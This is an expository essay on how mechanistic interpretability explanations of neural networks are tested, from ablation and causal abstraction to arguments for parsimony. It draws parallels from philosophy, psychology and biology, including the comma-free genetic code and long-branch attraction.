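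Miller and colleagues confirmed this on tiny transformers that a compiler builds from a given program, so the right answer is known. One of these transformers calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's activity with activity from another input leaves that information intact, so the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, which makes the connection seem essential. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on this model because they used replacement from other inputs, but researchers had graded them against the zero-ablation circuit. All three scored perfectly when graded against the circuit for replacement from other inputs.

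Some researchers have since repeated their experiments with another replacement for the ablated activity. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation, then reruns its main experiments with averages. It also lists *optimal ablation*, which replaces a part's activity with whatever constant harms the model least. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures how much the effect of a fixed set of heads changes with the replacement, without assuming that one circuit is correct for every replacement. Sometimes the choice of replacement makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies models that see examples of addition in which every answer is one too high, and learn to add the extra one. Ablating the heads responsible returned the model to ordinary addition with all three replacements tested.

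*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) measures faithfulness on a scale where 0 is the performance with everything ablated and 1 is the performance of the full model. Its completeness score is the same quantity for what remains after ablating the circuit, so a perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. This takes much less computation than Wang and colleagues' search through sets of heads, but it is a different test, although both are called completeness. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of finding circuits, scores them at several circuit sizes so that the result doesn't depend on one arbitrary cutoff. It has separate scores for how well a circuit does the task and how closely it matches the full model, including where the model does badly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests that matching the full model is the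 more useful goal for explaining the whole algorithm.

Another check is to compare a circuit with random sets of connections of the same size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) did this for 75 circuits, using 100 random sets for each, and every circuit outperformed all of its random sets. That rules out luck, but it doesn't show that a circuit is complete. A stricter test, *causal scrubbing*, replaces the network's activity on one input with its activity on other inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that even one of causal scrubbing's conditions was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. It uses mean ablation instead, and also checks that removing the parts identified as relevant destroys performance.

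### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

All of these tests use inputs like the ones from which the researchers derived the explanation. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, asked what happens on other inputs. They trained small transformers, with two layers and one attention head in each, on 200,000 strings of brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. The task was to predict the next closing bracket when the matching opening bracket was at least ten positions back. The models were perfect on test strings that used familiar patterns of opening and closing with different bracket types, nearly perfect on new patterns, and right about 75% of the time on strings nested deeper than any they had seen in training.

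The first layer computes how deeply each bracket is nested, and the second uses the depth to find the most recent unmatched bracket. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer with two methods researchers often use to make models readable. The layer's attention head compares lists of 32 numbers. In one method, they kept only the few directions in which these lists varied most across 1,000 training strings. In the other, they grouped the lists into clusters and replaced each list with the centre of its cluster. They then compared the simplified model's predictions with the original's.

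With four directions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time on familiar patterns. On new patterns, the original still did almost perfectly, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably. Even with eight directions, the simplified model often failed at depths 11 and 12 where the original succeeded. Anyone relying on the simplified model would therefore have underestimated the original. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplified versions keep coarse features, such as whether the depth is odd or even, and lose finer ones that the model needs for harder strings.

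A third simplification had the opposite effect. An attention head normally spreads its weight over several positions, but the researchers gave all the weight to the highest-scoring one. The idealized model was faithful on every test set except the one with deeper nesting, where it did slightly better than the real model. Potochnik could defend this idealization because it shows the main pattern, which is that the head finds the last unmatched bracket. But it leaves out the stray attention that contributes to failures on deep nesting, so it is not detailed enough to explain how often the model fails there.

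Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java functions. When they simplified one attention head at a time, the simplified model's predictions matched the original's more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was largest for tasks that need exact copying or matching. For words that had appeared earlier in the function, simplifying a single head cut agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. But there was no visible gap on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code gives other clues about which bracket comes next. Because the models were small and the researchers simplified only one component at a time, the results show that the gap can happen, but not how large it is in a commercial model.

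### Causal abstraction

A circuit identifies which parts of a network matter, and an algorithm, such as "find the repeated name and output the other one", describes what those parts compute. *Causal abstraction* is a theory of when such an algorithm correctly describes a network. Researchers match each variable in the algorithm to a group of activations. The algorithm fits if changing a variable always affects the algorithm's output in the same way that the matching change to the activations affects the network's output.

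Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task on two pairs of shapes, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. The obvious algorithm stores whether each pair matches in two intermediate variables, then compares them. For the input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". Copying in only the first variable from a run on another input, whose first pair doesn't match, changes the answer to "true", because neither pair now counts as matching. If the network implements the algorithm, copying the corresponding activations between the same two runs should also change its answer to "true". Geiger and colleagues call this an *interchange intervention*. They built a small network by hand to implement the algorithm, and confirmed by computer that it passes the test for all combinations of inputs.

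The test can expose what an explanation leaves out even when the explanation gives the right answer on every input. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers. The network subtracts each number from the other, replaces negative results with zero, adds both results to the sum of the two numbers, and halves the total. For 1 and 2, that is (0 + 1 + 3)/2 = 2. They present a simpler algorithm, which checks which number is larger and outputs it, as an exact abstraction of the network. But suppose that someone copies the network's two differences from a run on 6 and 1, which are 5 and 0, into the run on 1 and 2. The network outputs (5 + 0 + 3)/2 = 4. If the algorithm's check is likewise set to "the first number is larger", it outputs 1. The outputs differ because the network stores the size of the difference and the algorithm stores only its sign.

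### What counts as partial fit

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) considers a perfect fit unlikely for networks trained on complex tasks. Researchers therefore report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of interchange interventions for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. In an example from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), a network with two true-or-false inputs gives the correct output for all four input combinations. With 16 ordered pairs of combinations and two intermediate variables, there are 32 interventions. The network and the algorithm disagree on six of them, so the accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25%. Random guessing would agree about half the time because there are only two possible outputs, so a score like this is less impressive than it sounds.

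Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask whether an algorithm that scores 70% as an explanation of a network is mostly right or completely misleading. A single average doesn't distinguish an algorithm that fits perfectly on 70% of inputs from one that fits loosely on all of them. The paper therefore reports both the accuracy and the share of inputs for which the algorithm specifies intermediate steps. The second number is needed because an algorithm with no intermediate steps, such as "add the three numbers and output the sum", always fits perfectly but doesn't explain how the network computes the sum.

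Researchers trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. The network kept the three numbers separate up to layer 4 and had added them all by layer 11. No single explanation fit the layers in between well. The explanation that the network had added the first two numbers fit better than those based on other partial sums, but it still failed for some inputs. The researchers then used different algorithms to explain different inputs. On a second task, working out the truth value of short logical formulas, no single algorithm covered more than half of the 64 inputs with perfect accuracy, while combinations covered 75% or 88%. When the researchers lowered the required accuracy to 80%, every algorithm covered every input, so coverage no longer distinguished between them. A combined explanation is longer but matches the network more closely, and it shows which inputs each part covers.

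A high score can also come from the method of matching activations to variables. Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers train a translation that extracts it. Usually they allow only a rotation of the activations, which assumes that the network stores the variable along straight directions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) dropped that restriction and proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible translation can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment they reached 100% accuracy on the indirect object task with language models that could not do the task, because their parameters were still random. The translation was performing the computation that the algorithm was supposed to describe. A short algorithm with a very complicated translation is not a short explanation, because the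 translation counts towards its length, as a code's vocabulary does. Requiring straight directions avoids the problem, but there is evidence that networks store some variables in other ways, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled rule for how complicated a translation may be.

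## Whether simplicity is a sign of truth

Several explanations of the same network can pass every test a researcher has time to run, and many researchers would then pick the simplest. They don't need to justify that choice if they only want a readable explanation, but if they believe the network works that way, they need a reason to think that simpler explanations are more often true.

The principle people usually cite is *Ockham's razor*, named after William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century English philosopher who wrote that "plurality should not be posited without necessity". The entry on the razor in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the idea back to Aristotle, who held that nature does nothing in vain. Isaac Newton reused Aristotle's phrase in his rules of reasoning for physics, and in an unpublished manuscript he justified those rules on the grounds that God created the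 laws of nature. Since the early twentieth century, defenders of the razor have mostly appealed to probability instead.

### Silence and denial

Ockham's razor can mean two different rules. John Stuart Mill argued in 1865 that there is no point in explaining an event by A and B when A is enough. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this a razor of silence, because someone who follows it asserts A and leaves B open. Someone who follows a razor of denial prefers "A and not B". The psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan applied this stronger rule to animals in 1903, denying that an animal has a higher mental faculty when a lower one would explain its behaviour.

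An explanation that leaves out a claim is never less probable than one that includes it, since "A" can never be less probable than "A and B". But an explanation that denies the claim, "A and not B", is more probable than "A and B" only if B, given A, has a probability below one half.

Someone explaining a network can leave parts out without comment or deny that they matter. Saying that the name mover heads copy "Mary" into the prediction leaves open what the other heads in GPT-2 small do. It would be false to add that only the name mover heads can do this, because the backup heads can do it too. Anyone who claims that a circuit is complete is denying that the omitted parts matter, so they need evidence about those parts.

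### The Bayesian argument

Bayes' theorem gives a rule for comparing two explanations after seeing some evidence. Take the ratio of their probabilities beforehand and multiply it by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the evidence. The argument for simplicity then runs as follows:

1. The probabilities that an explanation gives to all the possible outcomes add up to 1.
2. A simpler explanation is less flexible. It concentrates its probability on fewer outcomes, so each of those gets more.
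3. The two explanations were equally probable beforehand.
4. So if the outcome is one that the simpler explanation favoured, the simpler explanation is now the more probable of the two.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model prefers "Mary" to "John" in sentences where either name would do. The simple explanation is that it has no preference, so each name has a 50% chance. The flexible explanation is that it has a preference of unknown strength, and before testing, the researcher considers every chance of "Mary" from 0 to 100% equally likely. With ten test sentences, the flexible explanation gives the same probability, 1 in 11, to every possible number of "Mary" answers from 0 to 10.

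| "Mary" answers out of 10 | Probability with no preference | Probability with an unknown preference | Explanation that gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.6% | 9.1% | No preference, by a factor of 2.7 |
| 7 | 11.7% | 9.1% | No preference, by a factor of 1.3 |
| 8 | 4.4% | 9.1% | Preference, by a factor of 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% | Preference, by a factor of 93 |

If the two explanations started out equally probable and the model answers "Mary" five times out of ten, the simple one now has a probability of 73%. The flexible explanation also allows a five–five split, but it would have allowed any other split equally well. This result does not depend on assuming that the world is simple.

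The Bayesian argument for simplicity assumes that simpler explanations are less flexible, which isn't always true. The curve y = sin(ax) has one adjustable number, yet with a suitable value of a it can pass as close as you like to almost any set of points with y-values between −1 and 1. And a long account of which head in a circuit attends to which word rules out far more than the short claim that "some heads process the names". The argument favors explanations that make specific predictions, so it favors short explanations only when they are also specific.

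The simpler explanation's advantage also depends on how the flexible explanation spreads its probability. If the researcher had expected any preference to be slight, with the chance of "Mary" between 40% and 60%, a five–five split would favour "no preference" by a factor of only about 1.07.

The calculation also assumes that the explanations started out equally probable. A researcher who had found a preference in nine out of ten earlier models might start at nine to one against "no preference". After the five–five split, that explanation would have a probability of only 23%. The statisticians Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed in 1921 that simpler equations should start with higher probabilities. This is partly justified, since the probabilities of an infinite list of equations can't all be the same if they add up to 1. They must eventually shrink toward zero, but the thousandth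 equation on the list could still be the most probable.

Karl Popper objected that simpler theories are often less probable. A straight line, y = a + bx, is the special case of y = a + bx + cx² in which c is zero. Whenever the first equation is true, so is the second, so the straight line can't be more probable. A defender of simplicity can reply that the line should be compared only with curves where c is not zero. That seems right, but the defender still needs a reason to think that c is more likely to be exactly zero than to be anything else. Such a reason is hard to find in a neural network, because nearly every part has some small effect.

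### The predictive argument

A false explanation can still predict well, and the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober built a defence of simplicity on this in 1994. They used a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, who had looked for a way to estimate how well a model fitted to one set of data will predict new data from the same source. His formula, the Akaike information criterion, is

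AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of adjustable parameters and L is the probability of the observed data when those parameters have their best-fitting values. The lower the AIC, the better the expected predictions.

The term 2k corrects for overfitting. Suppose a model gains a useless parameter, one whose true value is zero. Fitting still gives it a value that matches chance variation in the sample, and with a large sample this raises ln L by one half on average. The same value lowers the log-likelihood of new data by one half on average. The fit to the old data therefore overstates the fit to new data by about 1 per parameter, or k in total. Akaike subtracted k from ln L and multiplied the result by −2.

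Ten extra parameters add 20 to the first term of the AIC, so the AIC falls only if 2 ln L rises by more than 20, which means ln L must rise by more than 10. The richer model must therefore make the observed data more than e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable. Even if the ten parameters were useless, chance alone would raise ln L by about 5, half the required amount.

The model with the lower AIC may still be false. If the language model's real chance of answering "Mary" is 51%, then "no preference" is false. But a researcher who estimates the chance from ten sentences will typically be off by about 16 percentage points, while one who assumes 50% is off by 1. On average, the false assumption gives better predictions until the researcher has about 2,500 sentences, even though the network stays the same.

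The penalty also depends on the researcher's goal. A related formula, the Bayesian information criterion, approximates the Bayesian comparison above and replaces 2k with k ln n, where n is the number of observations. With 1,000 observations, ten extra parameters would have to raise ln L by about 35 to offset the penalty.

Forster and Sober hoped to draw wider lessons from their statistical argument, such as why astronomers should have preferred Copernicus's system to Ptolemy's. In *Model Selection*, the philosopher John Norton objects that the argument works because random noise obscures the true relation, whereas the case for Copernicus didn't depend essentially on noise.

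Norton's objection matters for interpretability because a network's calculations contain no measurement error. But researchers have only a limited sample of inputs, and an explanation with many adjustable details can fit chance features of that sample. The predictive argument therefore still applies, as long as the new inputs come from the same source as the old ones. That condition failed when Friedman and colleagues tested simplified models on unfamiliar bracket patterns.

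### One cause or two

Under Newton's rules, scientists should also assign the same causes to similar effects as far as possible. In a talk broadcast by PBS Wisconsin, Sober gives the example of Newton's own theory of motion, which covers both the moon and a falling apple. Earlier theories had separate laws for the heavens and the earth.

One reason to prefer a single cause is that one unlikely event is more probable than two. Suppose that one disease causes both of a patient's symptoms, that two other diseases cause one symptom each, and that each disease independently has probability p. The chance of having only the first disease is p(1 − p)², and the chance of having only the other two is p²(1 − p). If p is 0.1, the single disease is nine times as probable as the pair, but if p is 0.9, the pair is more probable. Lombrozo (2007) notes in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*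 that the argument needs p to be below one half, which is reasonable for diseases but might not hold elsewhere.

The other reason concerns correlation. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed in 1956 that when events are correlated and neither causes the other, they probably have a common cause. Sober compares likelihoods in such cases, which are the probabilities that rival hypotheses give to the observations. This shows what we have to assume.

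Two attention heads that are often active on the same sentences might be switched on by one shared earlier feature, or each by a feature of its own. Suppose any such feature is present in 10% of sentences, and a head is active 90% of the time when its feature is present and 10% of the time otherwise. With one shared feature, both heads are active in 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 9% of sentences. With separate features, each head is active in 18% of sentences, and both are active in 0.18², or about 3.2%. Seeing both heads active therefore favours the shared feature by a factor of 2.8.

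In general, if p is the feature's frequency and a and b are each head's chances of being active with and without it, the probability that both heads are active is higher by p(1 − p)(a − b)² with a shared feature than with separate ones. This difference is never negative, so one cause explains the joint activity at least as well as two, provided that a and b are the same under both hypotheses, the heads don't otherwise influence each other, and the separate features occur independently. In a network the last assumption is usually false, because all the parts process the same text, which acts as a common cause. If each head has its own detector for French, the two detectors will be active on the same sentences, and the difference disappears.

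Even a good argument for a common cause doesn't establish what the cause is. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example from child development. At around 18 months, children start sorting objects into categories and asking for the names of everything. The timing suggests a common cause, but it doesn't show that the cause is a new way of representing the world.

Sometimes both sides can claim to have the simpler explanation. If chimpanzees lose food when an experimenter sees them reach for it, they learn to reach where the experimenter can't see. Sceptics say this takes no extra ability, because the animals only need to track behaviour, which everyone agrees they can do. Their opponents reply that if chimpanzees understand what others see, that one ability explains all such experiments, whereas the sceptics need a new explanation for each. Researchers face a similar choice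 when they describe a network's character count as one intricate curve or as ten plain features.

### Simplicity as convenience

On one view, people prefer simple theories only because they are easier to use. In *Parsimony*, Sober finds it unsurprising that people find such theories attractive and easy to understand, but he is puzzled about why simplicity should bear on truth or accurate prediction. Popper offered another practical reason to prefer simple theories, which is that they rule out more and are therefore easier to refute. That is a good reason to test a simple theory first, but not to believe it before testing.

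The deflationary view, that simplicity is only a convenience, can't be quite right, since overfitting is real and a model with fewer parameters often predicts better. But people who defend simplicity rarely check whether the conditions for the Bayesian, predictive or common-cause arguments hold in their case. Where they don't, convenience may be the only reason left to prefer the simpler explanation. Convenience matters a lot when explaining networks, since nobody can follow a trillion parameters. It would still be a mistake to be more confident in an explanation because it is convenient, and experiments suggest that people readily do this.

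### How people judge simple explanations

Lombrozo asked students to diagnose Treda, an alien with sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease caused both symptoms, and two others each caused only one. When the students didn't know how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation.

Another 144 students also read how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease, with different numbers for different students. At one extreme, 50 aliens had the single disease, while 610 and 620 had the other two. If the diseases are independent, having both was then about ten times as probable as having the single one, but 39% of the students given these numbers still chose the single disease. Across all versions, the students adjusted to the numbers about as much as an ideal reasoner would, but as if they had started out thinking the simple explanation four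 times as probable (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6). The complex explanation therefore had to be about four times as probable before students chose it as often as the simple one.

A preference for a single cause can also distort how people remember the evidence. In a third experiment, students saw test results for individual aliens instead of reading totals. About 7% of the aliens had the single disease. When the two-disease explanation was twice as probable, students who still chose the single disease later estimated its frequency at 19% on average, compared with 8% among the others. When it was ten times as probable, the estimates were 29% and 10%. The second gap was not statistically significant on its own, but the two gaps combined were.

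People's preference for the simpler explanation shrinks when they don't have to work out the probabilities. When the odds favoured two diseases over one by three to two, 61% of students chose the single disease. When Lombrozo told other students how many aliens had both diseases, only 17% chose it. But the preference may not disappear. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, told 233 adults how probable each explanation was before the symptoms were known and how likely it was to produce them. After adjustment for those numbers, participants still rated the simpler explanation 13 points more probable on a 100-point scale. The gap was 28 points among people who had to estimate the numbers themselves.

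Pacer and Lombrozo, in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, found that people judge an explanation's simplicity by counting the causes it leaves unexplained, rather than all the causes it mentions. People don't always prefer the simpler explanation. In a study of 544 adults, *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, they strongly preferred it when one cause explained two independent effects, preferred it less when the causes explained a single effect, and preferred the more complex explanation in a third arrangement. Lim (2018) argues that people want an explanation to be as complex as the event it explains. If so, readers might distrust a short explanation of a large language model even when it is right.

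Producing an explanation has its own risks. In *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder taught 240 people to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two categories, "Dax" and "Kez". Each vehicle was a different colour, so participants could memorize them one by one. The categories also followed a pattern, with one suited to cold climates and the other to warm ones. Half the participants had to explain aloud why each vehicle belonged in its category, and the rest said whatever they were thinking.

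When the pattern had no exceptions, explaining did no harm. When two of the ten vehicles broke it, 52% of the explainers never sorted all ten correctly within 15 rounds, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. In a second experiment, participants learned which of ten people often gave to charity. Giving followed patterns in age and personality, again with exceptions. The explainers made more mistakes than people who only expected to explain later. The difference was clearest for the exceptions and remained in the fifth and last round, although participants had been shown the right answer every time.

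The participants were mostly students who had a few seconds per item, whereas interpretability researchers have months. But Peters and co-authors argue that scientists also overgeneralize by default. Williams and colleagues say that ignoring exceptions can help when the data are noisy. The exceptions in a network are not noise, though, and a researcher satisfied with the explanation "the model counts characters" would have had little reason to try the string "@@".

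### Assumptions about the subject matter

Sober once thought that simplicity was the same thing in every science and always counted in a theory's favour. He argued against this view in a 1988 book about reconstructing evolutionary history, according to *Ockham's Razors*, Velasco's review of Sober's 2015 book of the same name. Sober now defends two separate approaches, which he calls "parsimony paradigms" in *When is the simpler theory better?*, one based on likelihoods and one on model selection. Under either approach, an appeal to simplicity succeeds only when assumptions about the subject matter make the simpler hypothesis more probable or better at predicting, and those assumptions need evidence of their own. Norton goes a little further and treats simplicity as a stand-in for background facts that scientists could state directly.

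Whether a simpler explanation of a trained network is more likely to be true depends on how training shaped the network and how its parts depend on one another. If training tends to produce simple functions, researchers have some reason to consider simpler explanations more likely before testing them. But this holds only if the functions and the explanations are simple in the same sense, and a function that is easy for a network to learn may take pages to describe in English.

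A researcher who claims that the omitted parts don't matter has to assume that the network has few backup components. Dropout makes this assumption doubtful because it encourages redundancy like that of GPT-2 small's backup heads. Superposition may instead favour shared components, since a network with limited capacity can save space by using one feature for many purposes. Which of these opposing pressures is stronger probably differs between models and behaviours.

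Researchers can test some of these assumptions directly. If they suspect that one feature drives two heads, they can ablate the feature and see whether both heads become inactive. Assumptions about training are harder to check on a single finished network because they concern all the networks that the same procedure could have produced, so researchers have to train many networks, preferably on tasks whose possible solutions they already know.

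## Parsimony in biology and neuroscience

Biology has a long history of simple explanations that researchers adopted before they could test them and tested later. This history shows how well a preference for simplicity works when the assumptions behind it are wrong.

### The comma-free code

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and cells use 20 standard kinds. DNA holds the instructions for the chain, and a cell copies them into RNA, a string of the chemical letters A, C, G and U. One letter could specify only 4 amino acids and two letters only 16, so the code needs at least three letters per amino acid, which allow 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. In the mid-1950s nobody knew which triplets stood for which amino acids, or why there were 64 triplets for only 20 amino acids.

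A string of triplets has no punctuation, so a cell that starts one letter late will read a different message. To solve this problem, Crick, Griffith and Orgel (1956) supposed in *Comma-less Codes* that only some triplets have a meaning, and that any triplet straddling two meaningful neighbours has none. Every message could then be read in just one way.

This severely limits the number of meaningful triplets. AAA can't be one, because someone reading AAAAAA could start at the wrong letter and still find AAA. The same goes for CCC, GGG and UUU. The other 60 form groups of three that are rotations of one another, such as AGU, GUA and UAG. If AGU has a meaning, then AGUAGU also contains GUA and UAG in the wrong positions, so those two must be meaningless. Each group can supply at most one triplet:

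(64 − 4) / 3 = 20.

One code that reaches this limit puts the letters in the order A, C, G, U and allows a triplet only if the second letter comes after the first and the third does not come after the second. ACA and CGA qualify, for example. A reader who starts one letter late gets triplets whose second letter never comes after the first, and one who starts two letters late gets triplets whose third letter always comes after the second, so neither ever finds an allowed triplet. There are 1 × 2 allowed triplets with C in the middle, 2 × 3 with G and 3 × 4 with U, for a total of 20.

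The match with the number of amino acids impressed people. According to Roth's history of the episode, *Deciphering the Genetic Code*, the idea dominated the next few years, and experimenters looked for agreement with it. Its inventors were more careful. They ended their 1956 note by remarking that the question makes a nice problem in any case, and when they published the idea in 1957, they warned that the arguments were too precarious to inspire much confidence without experiments.

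In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei added RNA made only of U to a cell extract that could build proteins. According to ChemistryViews, they measured 40 to 60 radioactive decays per minute per milligram of protein without the artificial RNA and 39,800 with it. The extract had built a chain of a single amino acid, phenylalanine. UUU therefore coded for phenylalanine, although the comma-free code did not allow UUU to code for any amino acid.

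By 1966 biologists had worked out the whole genetic code. Of the 64 triplets, 61 specify an amino acid and three mean "stop". Some amino acids have one triplet and others have as many as six. The cell starts reading at a particular signal and moves along three letters at a time. In 1956 Crick and his co-authors had considered reading from a fixed starting point, but they had no evidence for or against it and instead developed the idea of a code that needs no starting point.

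The number 20 was weaker evidence than it seemed. The physicist George Gamow had already proposed a quite different code, in which amino acids fit into diamond-shaped gaps in the DNA, and it also gave exactly 20 but was wrong. Theorists were trying many schemes and were most interested in those that gave 20, so at least one false scheme was likely to do so. Under the Bayesian argument for simplicity, an explanation gains much less support from matching a number if it was chosen to match that number.

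The elegant code would also have worked poorly in a living cell. *Evolution and multilevel optimization of the genetic code* (2007) points out that it has no synonymous triplets, so most changes to a single letter would produce a meaningless triplet and ruin the protein. This slightly overstates the problem for the set constructed above, where 80 of the 180 possible changes have this effect. But in the real code, only about one change in twenty creates a new stop signal, and about a quarter don't alter the protein at all. The real code's redundancy protects the cell from errors, though it looks wasteful if one only counts triplets.

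### Crick's warning

In his 1988 memoir, *What Mad Pursuit*, Crick called Ockham's razor a useful tool in the physical sciences but a very dangerous one in biology, and thought it rash to let simplicity and elegance guide biological research. In *Elegance and beauty in scientific theories*, an interview recorded in 1993, he argued that elegance may be a good sign in basic physics, but that organisms are products of evolution, which makes very complicated things.

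His example was the copying of DNA. In outline, the two strands separate and each serves as a template for a new strand. In practice, the cell starts with a short piece of RNA, attaches DNA to the end of it, cuts the RNA out again and fills the gap, while other proteins unwind the helix and join it back together. An engineer might have left out the RNA. Evolution can't start over, so a clumsy step that works tends to stay, and later steps come to depend on it.

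Crick believed that the double helix is simple because it dates from near the origin of life, when things had to be simple. The idea behind the copying of DNA is also simple, but the machinery that does it is elaborate. His warning applies to anyone who guesses the machinery from the idea, as he had done with the genetic code.

### One mutation and a hundred thousand variants

A single cause is sometimes enough to explain a disease. *Genetic Variation and Sickle Cell Disease Severity* describes sickle-cell disease as the most common single-gene disorder in the world. Most patients inherit the same genetic change from both parents. It swaps one amino acid for another in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. When oxygen is low, the altered haemoglobin forms rigid fibres that make the cells stiff, sticky and brittle. The cells block small blood vessels and break apart,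 causing severe pain, organ damage and early death.

That explanation accounts for why someone has the disease, but not for how ill they will be. Babies make a different haemoglobin before birth, which stays out of the fibres. Some people go on making more of it than others, and they tend to have milder disease. *A genetic risk score based on BCL11A and HBS1L‐MYB variants* lists several other places in the genome that affect how much they make. *Sickle Cell Disease* adds that alpha thalassaemia, another inherited blood condition, reduces the destruction of red cells. *Beyond Mendel* argues more generally that studying single mutations has worked well for "making or breaking" a trait but greatly oversimplifies the variation between individuals.

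Height, by contrast, appears to be affected by a very large number of genetic *variants*, places where people's DNA differs. *An Expanded View of Complex Traits* (Boyle, Li and Pritchard, 2017) starts from a study that compared the DNA of many people and found 697 places where a variant was more common in taller people. Together, these explained 16% of the variation in height. The paper then examines the variants that fell short of statistical significance. The median variant in the whole genome was associated with a height difference of 0.14 millimetres, a tenth of the figure for the significant variants, and most variants were associated with a difference in the same direction in a separate group of people. The paper estimates that more than 100,000 variants have their own effect on height.

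Larger studies have since found many more variants associated with height. *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals* (Hawkes, Wright and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 5.4 million people that identified 12,111 common variants, which account for about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry. Genetic differences of all kinds account for about 80%. The new list has seventeen times as many variants as the earlier one but explains two and a half times as much variation, so its average variant explains about a seventh as much. Hawkes and colleagues also looked for rare variants, and 73 of the 75 that held up in a second population lay within 100,000 DNA letters of a variant already on the list. Those stretches cover about 44% of the genome, so many of the rare variants would have fallen there by chance.

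Boyle and colleagues proposed the *omnigenic model* to explain this pattern. A modest number of core genes affect a trait directly. But the genes active in a cell regulate one another through such a dense network that nearly any of them can slightly affect the core genes. These other, peripheral genes far outnumber the core genes, so together they account for most of the inherited variation. In schizophrenia, for example, genes active only in the brain contribute more per variant, but genes active throughout the body contribute more in total because there are so many of them. When Boyle and colleagues sorted genes by function, the largest category, genes for proteins that bind to other proteins, contributed the most to each of the three diseases they studied.

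Some geneticists accept this evidence but question whether it is useful to divide genes into core and peripheral ones. Boyle and colleagues themselves allow that the division may be a matter of degree. A list of core genes could correctly describe how a trait works and still explain little of why people differ in that trait. Similarly, a small circuit found in a neural network could correctly describe a mechanism but explain little of why the network's outputs differ, if the rest of the network contributes thousands of small effects.

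The height results also fit a very simple theory. The statistician Ronald Fisher showed in 1918 that if many genes each have a small effect, a trait will follow a bell curve, and a family's children will be spread around the average of their parents' genetic values. Animal breeders used this theory for most of a century without knowing any of the genes involved. It is accurate because there are so many causes, and it is much more useful to a breeder than a list of the 697 strongest variants would be, but it can't be used to identify which gene a drug should target.

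### Evolutionary trees with the fewest changes

Biologists who reconstruct the family tree of a group of species have often used parsimony as an explicit rule. They record each species' traits, work out how many evolutionary changes each possible tree would need to produce them, and choose the tree that needs the fewest. *Cases in which Parsimony or Compatibility Methods Will be Positively Misleading* (Felsenstein, 1978) shows that in some cases, more data make this rule more likely to choose the wrong tree.

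In Felsenstein's example, species A and B are the closest relatives, and C branched off earlier. Each characteristic starts in state 0 and may change to state 1, but never changes back. The branches leading to A and to C are long, either because more time has passed or because evolution was faster, and a characteristic changes on each with probability P. The branch to B and the branch that A and B share before they split are short, and a characteristic changes on each with probability Q. A characteristic helps choose between the trees only if exactly two species have the changed state. The numbers below are for P = 0.4 and Q = 0.05, assuming no changes before C branched off.

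| Species that share the changed state | Probability | Expected number in 1,000 characteristics | Tree that needs only one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (1 − P)[Q + (1 − Q)PQ] | 41 | A with B (the true tree) |
| A and C | P²(1 − Q)² | 144 | A with C |
| B and C | P(1 − P)Q(1 − Q) | 11 | B with C |

Parsimony chooses the tree with the most support in the third column, so it groups A with C. A and C share many characteristics because both changed so often that the same change frequently happened separately in each. A biologist who compares ten characteristics might still find the true tree by luck, but one who compares 10,000 will almost certainly choose the wrong tree and be very confident in it.

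Felsenstein worked out when this happens. For small Q, parsimony goes wrong if P is greater than about √Q, which is 0.22 when Q is 0.05. If evolution were five times slower everywhere, P would be 0.08 and Q would be 0.01. The long branches would still change eight times as often as the short ones, but the limit would be 0.1, so parsimony would find the true tree. It would also find the true tree in this example if all the branches changed at the same rate. Parsimony therefore works when the same change seldom happens twice or when no lineage changes much faster than the others. Felsenstein noted that readers could take the result as a warning about parsimony or, if they found the conditions extreme enough, as a defence of it.

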